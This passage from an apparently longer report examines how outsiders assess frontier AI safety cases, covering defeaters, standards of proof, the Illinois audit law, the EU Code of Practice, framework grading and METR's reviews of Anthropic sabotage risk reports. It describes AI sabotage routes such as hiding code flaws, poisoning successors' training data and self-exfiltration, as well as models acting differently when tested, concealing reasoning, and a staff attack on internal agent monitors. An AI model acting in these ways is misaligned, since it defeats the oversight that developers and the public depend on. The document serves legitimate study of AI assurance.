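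### Three defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason for doubting part of a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes doubts about an inference, the evidence and the claim itself. The misuse safety case can be doubted on all three grounds.

**The safeguards could fail after the tests.** This defeater challenges the inference from low risk today to low risk next month. Somebody might publish a jailbreak that works on every question. The developer replies with a simulation in which the risk takes three months to rise above T after such a jailbreak appears, because attackers still need time to do the work, and it has promised to react within one month.

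That is a good answer to the defeater when an attack takes many months to prepare, but Clymer and colleagues concede that the developer probably couldn't react in time to a much quicker one. The three-month figure also comes from sample settings, so an assessor should rerun the simulation with faster attackers.

**The model could behave differently during tests.** If so, the red team's results are poor evidence. The developer replies that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and that a model with bad goals would be unlikely to help novices do this particular harm. The first reply was a judgement about the models of early 2025, so a developer needs new evidence to reuse it for a newer model. The second reply depends less on the model's ability. An assessor could reasonably leave this defeater open until the developer has tested the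 current model.

**A thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.** This contradicts the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The only answer in the safety case is a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That judgement is weak if foreign governments want the model. For the virology model, a 1% yearly chance of theft was enough on its own to reach the limit of 1 in 100,000.

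The third defeater stands. The developer could improve its security and add evidence about it, or narrow the top claim to cover only the copy on its own servers. Narrowing the claim would be honest, but the public would still bear the risk of theft. Until the developer does either, the assessor should rule that the developer has not made its case.

### What an assessor could require of the argument

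For self-driving cars, assessors can use UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists many topics that a manufacturer's safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but largely lets the manufacturer choose how to argue each point. The lists make it harder to forget a hazard. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, so a manufacturer needs one from elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues say a common choice is being at least as safe as a human driver.

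Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have helped write templates that show which claims and evidence a particular kind of AI safety case needs. One of them, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), is for a developer that argues its model isn't capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. The developer must show that the model wouldn't help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. An assessor can use the template to find missing steps in the developer's argument. The template covers only cyber risk, and according to the paper, a full safety case for every risk from a frontier model was not feasible in 2024.

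The strictest method is Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They want an argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have dealt with all credible doubts and none remains that could change the decision. Each step must also be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. A "side-claim" states the condition that makes a step deductive. For instance, if a developer splits the total risk into a list of hazards, the side-claim is that the list is complete. An assessor who tested that claim might notice that theft is missing.

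Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence measures from what the developer wants to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American bombers in the Second World War. The bombers that came back had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, because bombers hit in the engines had crashed and their holes weren't counted. The count therefore didn't show that the fuselage needed more armour. An AI developer's record of jailbreaks has the same weakness if it contains only the ones the developer detected.

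A developer can respond to a defeater by refuting it, by changing the system or the argument, or by accepting it as a "residual doubt". The risk from each residual doubt, and from all of them combined, must be below "some threshold for concern". For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

Assurance 2.0 suits aircraft and reactors better than AI. No one can test an airliner's software for a billion hours, but certifiers have reasons to trust the design before testing starts. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who is already 95% sure that software contains no critical faults can expect about ten more failure-free hours for every one observed, instead of just one. That initial trust depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a frontier model. An assessor who insisted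 on it would have to reject every frontier model. The method is still a good source of questions to put to a developer.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. As Buhl and colleagues put it, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it isn't. If evidence is missing, the developer fails. Reversing the burden would reward a developer for not running a test, since the developer controls most of the evidence.

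The standard of proof is how convincing the argument has to be. In an ordinary civil case, an English or American court asks whether a claim is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally decline to put a number on that, but 95% can serve as an illustration.

The virology model with the better filter had a central risk estimate of 1 in 200,000 a year, with a 90% range from one-ninth to nine times that figure. The assessor's confidence depends on which top claim the developer makes.

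| Claim: the yearly risk is below | Confidence that it is true | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 96% | Shown | Shown |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | Shown | Not shown |
| 1 in a million | 11% | Not shown | Not shown |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the verdict on the middle claim depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can't prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk is below the limit, and an opponent can't show that it is more likely than not to be above it.

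An assessor can choose the standard by comparing the two possible mistakes. If p is the confidence that the claim is true, R the harm from wrongly approving the model and B the harm from wrongly blocking it, approval does less expected harm when

p > R ÷ (R + B)

A "more likely than not" standard of proof is right if wrongly approving a model is as bad as wrongly blocking it, and a 95% standard is right if wrongly approving it is 19 times worse. The higher standard is easier to defend when the possible harm is a thousand deaths and blocking the model would delay it by a few months. But if the limit is a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the actual risk is 1 in 90,000, wrongly approving the model does little extra harm. The assessor therefore also needs to know how far above the limit the risk might be.

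The standard has to apply to the top claim, because doubts about the supporting claims accumulate. If seven independent claims are each 60% likely, each is more likely than not, but the chance that all seven are true is 0.6^7, or about 3%. Barrett and colleagues took a small, seven-part piece of the cyber template and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole piece required 99.3% confidence in each part. They thought this would be very hard to reach for judgements about the future, such as whether company executives would take a profitable model offline within a day if it became unsafe. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim would make the target easier to reach.

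### Can anyone calculate the confidence?

Several researchers have proposed formulas that combine confidence in each piece of evidence into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such proposals for NASA. They changed the inventors' own examples slightly and got implausible answers from all of them. Three kinds of failure stand out:

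- With 20 sub-claims, 19 of them well supported and one hardly at all, many methods still gave high confidence in the top claim.
- If a method averages two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50%, the result is 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten smaller claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything.
- In one method, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 89% to 86%.

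Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the assessor should first check whether the argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. A nearly unsupported sub-claim would fail that check. They call the splitting example contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one big one. Their new method multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list of hazards, so the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and would be almost zero if it were 0.01%. They also no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use, including those Barrett and colleagues applied to AI, because these always gave low confidence for the top claim and took little account of how the argument worked.

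The reply deals with the counterexamples, but only by requiring people to judge whether each step is sound before the calculation starts, which is the hardest part. If an assessor wrongly accepts a step, the mistake won't show up in the result. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively.

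Barrett and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, play 50 experts and estimate how likely each of eight defeaters of the cyber template was to stand. Seven got between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the tests, got 19%. The results barely changed when they repeated the exercise. However, such similar figures for seven different defeaters aren't much help in choosing between them. Estimates like these may help a developer decide what to investigate first, but they are too unreliable to show that a case has reached 95%.

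### Nimrod, and the habit of looking for good news

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air. Shortly before the accident, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that missed this danger.

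Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the company meant to give independent advice, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork, although it was their best chance of finding the flaw.

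The engineer Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. Leveson wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. An AI company with a release date and competitors has even more reason to find evidence that its system is safe.

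Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger and blame poor practice. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". They want developers to build the case from the start of design, and complain that AI researchers tend to write theirs when a model is finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on deliberately searching for defeaters. They also allow a developer to start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, which comes close to what Leveson wanted. Haddon-Cave himself proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence later rejected this idea.

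There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think they work, but practitioners may have a confirmation bias too. Defenders of safety cases describe what a good one would look like, but that doesn't show that a company under pressure will write one. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed, so appointing one is clearly not enough. Someone assessing an AI safety case should read the underlying evidence and list defeaters, the reasons the argument might be wrong, before seeing the developer's list.

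### The missing limit is in the top claim

Suppose a developer proves beyond reasonable doubt that its model's yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100. The argument meets the standard of proof, but the risk could still be very high. The standard sets how sure an assessor must be that a claim is true, and somebody still has to decide whether a model that fits the claim is safe enough.

HSE's guidance gave offshore operators a figure to meet. Accidents should disable a platform's refuge, where the crew would shelter, no more than about once in 1,000 years. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set the objective where the law requires safety cases. AI developers have no such figure, so they set the standard themselves when they word the top claim of a safety case.

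Some claims set the limit on risk only with an adjective. The cyber template's top claim is that the model does not pose "unacceptable" risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". An assessor still has to decide what those words mean. The example from Feakins and colleagues instead claims that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". If that means there is no risk at all, no developer could prove it about a powerful model.

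Other wordings compare risk with a baseline, which could itself be far too dangerous. Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction counts only "material" uplift beyond public tools, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the model's contribution to biological weapons is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models that anyone can download. Neither phrase specifies how much extra risk would be material.

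Even a numerical threshold involves several choices. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That is 100 times stricter than the extended British limit and 100 times looser than the Dutch one. Clymer and colleagues ask whether harm exceeds a limit, T, "in expectation", which means comparing the average with T. With the better filter, the virology model's average risk was above 1 in 100,000 while its median was below, so it would fail a limit of 1 in 100,000 if judged by the average but pass if judged by the median.

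An assessor can refuse to review a safety case until its top claim states a likelihood, a severity and a baseline. The assessor can then report separately on whether the argument supports the claim and whether the limit in the claim is defensible. To judge the limit, the assessor has to go back to borrowed limits, costs and comparisons, and the answer depends partly on who chose the limit. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer could set the limit, T, by putting figures on the risk levels in its own safety framework. The developer would then be writing the argument and also choosing the limit it has to meet.

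## Checking a company against its own framework

A developer that makes a safety case usually chooses the claim it has to prove. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have given developers a similar choice, because each developer writes its own safety framework and is then legally required to follow it. An assessor who checks a company against its framework doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the company already decided that in the framework. The assessor mostly has to establish facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised to run.

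The resulting verdict can be reliable and still provide little evidence about safety. If the virology company promises to test its filter every month and does so, it has complied, even if the tests show that half of all attackers get through.

### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois is the first American state to require an outside audit. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July.

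Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework from 1 January 2028. The framework must cover the same ten matters as in California. The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, under these rules:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.
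- The auditor must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. It may make the auditor read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking.
- The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the company's internal controls. It must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.
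- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls this audit "relatively modest" because it tests whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The Act's text supports that reading. The auditor checks compliance with one section, which covers the framework and a few related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model and making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Since the framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations, the auditor can check that the review took place as described, but the section does not require the auditor to judge whether the review reached the right answer.

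Assessing internal controls goes a little further. An auditor could report, for example, that the executive responsible for safety has no real power to stop a release. But that finding is still about whether the company can keep its promises, not whether the promises are good enough.

Trade groups opposed the audit as premature, saying there were no certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center replied that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop them. The audit's narrow scope also makes the lack of agreed standards less of a problem, because an auditor who only checks compliance can use the developer's framework as the standard. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during later negotiations.

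A company that breaks its own framework violates the Act. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The Act has no penalty for promising too little, as long as the framework covers the ten matters. A company can also rewrite a promise it no longer wants to keep. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Act sets no standard for the justification.

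### The European version

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must set risk acceptance criteria and explain why meeting them would keep the risk acceptable. For the main catastrophic risks, the criteria are tiers, which are measurable levels of danger. The company must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

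The virology company might put textbook knowledge in tier 1 and the ability to coach a biology graduate through the laboratory work in tier 2. It might then judge a tier 2 model acceptable only if a filter stops 99% of attackers.

The company also has to leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the tests, the tests missed some of its abilities, or attackers find a way around the safeguards. If a model scores just below tier 2, the company should probably treat it as a tier 2 model. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or take other suitable measures, and then assess the risk again before going ahead.

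Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, unless it qualifies as "similarly safe" or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. If the company finds nobody, it must take the extra uncertainty into account. The evaluators supply evidence, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it is following that framework. The Code separates adequacy from compliance, as Illinois does, but it has the company judge both.

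The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework and can disagree with it. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has met its duties under the AI Act. If the company's criteria look too lax, the AI Office can take several steps under the Act:

1. Demand documents and discuss the problem with the company.
2. Test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so.
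3. Require the company to meet its legal duties, and to add safeguards if the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a risk at EU level.
4. Require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

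An EU official can therefore reject a company's criteria, which an Illinois auditor can't do. But because the law sets no limit on probability, the official would have to decide in each case how much risk is too much, and might have to defend that decision in court.

### How to turn a promise into a test

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for checking whether a company follows its own framework. The plan covers only compliance reviews, which the paper distinguishes from adequacy reviews that assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks.

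Many promises are too general to check directly. For example, if a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model, a reviewer could assess that promise in three ways.

| Method | What the reviewer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the promise as written | Decides whether the company complied fully, partly or not at all | Two reviewers may read the promise differently |
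| Use a list of controls | Checks a random sample of specific measures, such as two named staff who monitor the safety case, a threat review every quarter and a meeting after each release | Somebody has to choose the measures, and they may go out of date |
| Rate the process | Places it on a five-level scale from improvised to excellent, and usually requires the third level, a fully defined process that staff follow consistently | It is expensive, and may reward tidy procedures more than quick fixes |

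A list of controls makes the review more objective, but the company, or a firm it hires, usually draws up the list. A promise that sounds demanding in the published framework can become easy to meet in the internal list. For example, if the only control for the safety case is a yearly meeting, the company can pass by holding the meeting. An assessor should therefore publish, or at least describe, the controls along with the result.

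Homewood and colleagues also compare possible reviewers. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Firms that test AI models have the opposite strengths. A combined team would cover both areas but cost more, and there is some risk that nobody would take responsibility for the whole result.

Reviews can differ enormously in depth, so a company can truthfully advertise an independent review even if it was shallow. In the least thorough version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place. In the most thorough, experts also interview staff, inspect technical systems and publish a summary every year, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

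Even a thorough reviewer relies on employees for information. They sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers, but they may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or will profit from a launch. The reviewer may also be reluctant to upset a large client. The Illinois ban on financial interests removes some of this pressure, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

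### How sure is the auditor?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. The level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor does | When it could be ready |
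|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests one system from outside, with some safeguards switched off, and reads selected documents | Already in use |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff and checks that the model under test is the one in use | 2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Has full access to every model, can examine any decision and monitors systems continuously | Possibly early 2027 |
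| 4, very high | Continuous | Sends in several independent teams, inspects without warning and checks the computer hardware for tampering | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. The audit can reveal an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents, but not a second model that the company never mentioned. At level 2, the auditor can catch carelessness, or a company that reports only its most favourable test results. Only levels 3 and 4 are meant to deal with deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

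The Illinois Act doesn't specify which level an audit must reach. An auditor that uses its access rights fully might approach level 2, while one that does the minimum might barely reach level 1. If the report states the level, a reader can at least tell which kind of audit took place.

A company might comply on the day of the audit and stop a week later. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to expire when one of them no longer holds. If the virology company replaced its filter in March, a January finding about the old filter would expire then, rather than at the next yearly audit.

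They also want auditors to go beyond the company's own rules by comparing its practices with regulations and industry best practice, and by choosing some of the measures themselves. This would let an auditor criticise a framework that requires too little, although even industry best practice may leave too much risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, takes a narrower view. In August 2025 it described three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work, for example by repeating its tests. They can test the model with their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusions are robust. They can also supply expertise the developer's staff lacks, such as knowledge of pathogens. The Forum's account does not cover checks on whether a company has obeyed a regulation.

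One form of confirmation, which the Forum calls a holistic review, comes close to judging whether mitigations are adequate. The reviewer follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision to release and looks for gaps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This is much like examining a safety case, and here too the developer sets the limit for acceptable risk.

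### Grading the framework itself

An assessor can also grade the framework itself before checking whether the company follows it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, is an early proposal for doing this. It sets out seven criteria, each graded from A to F, which cover whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. The paper does not grade any company. An assessor who used the rubric to do so would need a view on what risk is acceptable before awarding an A for keeping risk acceptable.

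*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, avoids that problem by marking what a framework contains. They marked 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Marks run from 0% if the framework doesn't mention a practice, through 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, to 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") earn higher marks than tentative ones ("we may consider").

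The criteria have different weights within four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, which gives

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

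Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%. It earned 75% for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from online fraud, but only 10% for setting a tolerance that combined probability and severity. No company scored higher on that measure, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on the tolerance. An auditor checking these companies against their own frameworks therefore has no risk limit to use.

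The researchers acknowledge that their scores have limits. They marked whether a framework contains a promise, not whether the promise is good, so a company could earn a high mark for a clear capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Weighting the four areas equally is also a judgement. SaferAI has a conflict of interest, which the researchers disclosed, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The marks also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's are for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

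Other graders have reached different results. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and the website AI Lab Watch gave it 5%, though both gave Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, such as safety research. Scores are only comparable within the same test, and an assessor shouldn't treat 34% as a pass or a fail.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that the frameworks assume more confidence in managing the danger than companies can justify. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI. If the paper is right, a company could write a precise framework, follow every line of it and still be taking an unacceptable risk. A compliance review couldn't reveal this, because the mistake would be in the framework.

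### The company that promises most

Suppose the virology company runs 300 full-scale trial attacks before release. Four of them (about 1.3%) succeed, and the company releases the model. Whether the company has complied with its framework depends on what it promised there.

| Promise in the framework | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "We may ask outside experts to test our safeguards" | Complied |
| "We will use safeguards that we consider appropriate" | Complied |
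| "We will release only if fewer than 10% of trial attacks succeed" | Complied |
| "We will release only if fewer than 1% of trial attacks succeed" | Breached |

The public faces the same risk in every case, but only the company with the strictest promise could face a penalty in Illinois. This gives companies a legal reason to make weaker promises. The third promise is as precise as the fourth but much weaker, so a more specific promise isn't necessarily more protective.

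The first promise resembles one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before deciding whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Homewood and colleagues and the NYU Stern Center both cite this wording as an example of a commitment that is hard to audit. Homewood and colleagues warn that enough promises like this could turn a review into a box-ticking exercise.

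They reply that reviews can improve the promises. A reviewer could report that a commitment is too vague to test and ask the company to clarify it. The company might then replace "may consult experts" with a rule about when it will consult them. After several rounds, the framework would contain fewer promises that are too vague to break. The Illinois audit could work this way too, since auditors who find material deviations must include any recommendations for improving the company's compliance processes. Clearer wording would be an obvious recommendation.

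This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. That suggests reviews help companies keep their promises, but it isn't evidence that companies respond by making stricter ones. Homewood and colleagues give no example of an AI company that tightened its framework after an outside review.

SaferAI's scores are weak evidence in favour of compliance reviews. Anthropic and G42, the two companies that had committed to such reviews by May 2025, ranked first and third. However, a careful company may be more likely both to write a good framework and to accept a review, and promising reviews directly raises a company's score. Anthropic also limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

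There is better evidence that companies weaken their promises when they are free to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares successive versions from two companies:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It may show outside experts unredacted versions of what it publishes |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases | It "may notify" law enforcement |
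| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | It "will" update its safety cases | It "may" update them if it thinks this necessary |

The most worrying change was xAI's removal of specific capability thresholds from its final framework, published in August 2025. The February draft had contained them, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. A reviewer who used the final version would find no breach.

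SaferAI's researchers caution that a company may simplify its public framework while improving what it does in private, or may have learned that an earlier promise was a mistake. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for their changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation applies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. Readers can therefore judge that change on its merits, but the case also shows that a company can promise outside reviews and still remove one of its most important commitments.

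Companies made all of these changes before any duty to be audited applied, so the changes can't show what effect a compulsory audit would have. An audit with penalties could lead companies to make clearer promises, if reviewers ask for them, or vaguer ones, if lawyers advise against promises the company could break.

An assessor can reduce the advantage of being vague by refusing to count an untestable promise as kept. The assessor would instead mark it "cannot determine", an option that Homewood and colleagues also mention. The assessor can also compare the framework with every earlier version and list the promises the company has weakened or removed. If Illinois auditors do both from 2028, their reports would show within a few years whether the number of untestable promises is falling and whether their replacements are stricter.

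## What outside reviewers of AI companies have ruled so far

A compliance audit shows whether a company did what it promised. A few outsiders have asked the harder question of whether the company is right about how dangerous its models are. The most complete public record of their answers comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR lists five reviews, published between October 2025 and November 2026, of documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk.

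Anthropic calls these documents risk reports. It presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR's reviews have instead depended on agreements with Anthropic.

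### The first review and its rating scheme

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's computers. It made three general arguments against all nine: Opus 4 was too unreliable on long tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

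Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review by its own staff, sample test data, and answers to questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It then rated each major claim in three ways:

- **Adequacy of information:** did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave gaps it could easily have filled?
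- **Analytical rigour:** did the reasoning support the claim, with the right degree of confidence?
- **Agreement:** did METR believe the claim, given this evidence and anything it knew from elsewhere?

METR also graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, while a critical issue is likely to overturn it. "Adequacy" in this scheme refers to the adequacy of the information, so a claim can get the top grade, "sufficient", even if the safeguards it describes are poor.

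METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes, and "mostly" agreed with two of the three general arguments. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without revealing them in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it answers, and that the tests Anthropic described might not detect this. METR still thought this was unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had shown no sign of it. It concluded that the risk was low.

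The review also improved the document. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. This is some evidence that outside review leads companies to write better arguments, although a better argument doesn't make the model any safer.

### A verdict that relied on the release

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* addressed the same question for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found the argument less convincing because several supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested in some cases, which would make good results less reassuring. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's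 tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability emerging. Nobody has that evidence before a release, so an assessor asked to approve one could not have been as confident in the same verdict. A few weeks without an incident are also very weak evidence about rare catastrophes, though they are better evidence about what a model can do, since many users would probably notice a dramatic new ability.

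Two weeks later METR published the results of a different exercise, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR reported that the staff member found several new weaknesses. This doesn't contradict the low risk rating, because a weakness in a safeguard does little harm if the model can't or won't exploit it. But the more weaknesses there are, the more the rating depends on the model's limits and good behaviour rather than on mitigations.

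### May 2026: a believable conclusion with weak evidence

The next review shows most clearly how a reviewer can accept a company's conclusion and reject its case. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. The argument went roughly like this:

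1. The model could already pass most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to work alone, so those tests could no longer rule anything out.
2. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.
3. None of them believed that it met this threshold, so it couldn't fully automate AI research.
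4. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and the company used it as an early indicator for other fields.
5. The risk was therefore very low.

The most damaging criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the survey's lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it. Even if every employee chose it, the survey would show only that staff thought replacement less likely than not, which is far from showing a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

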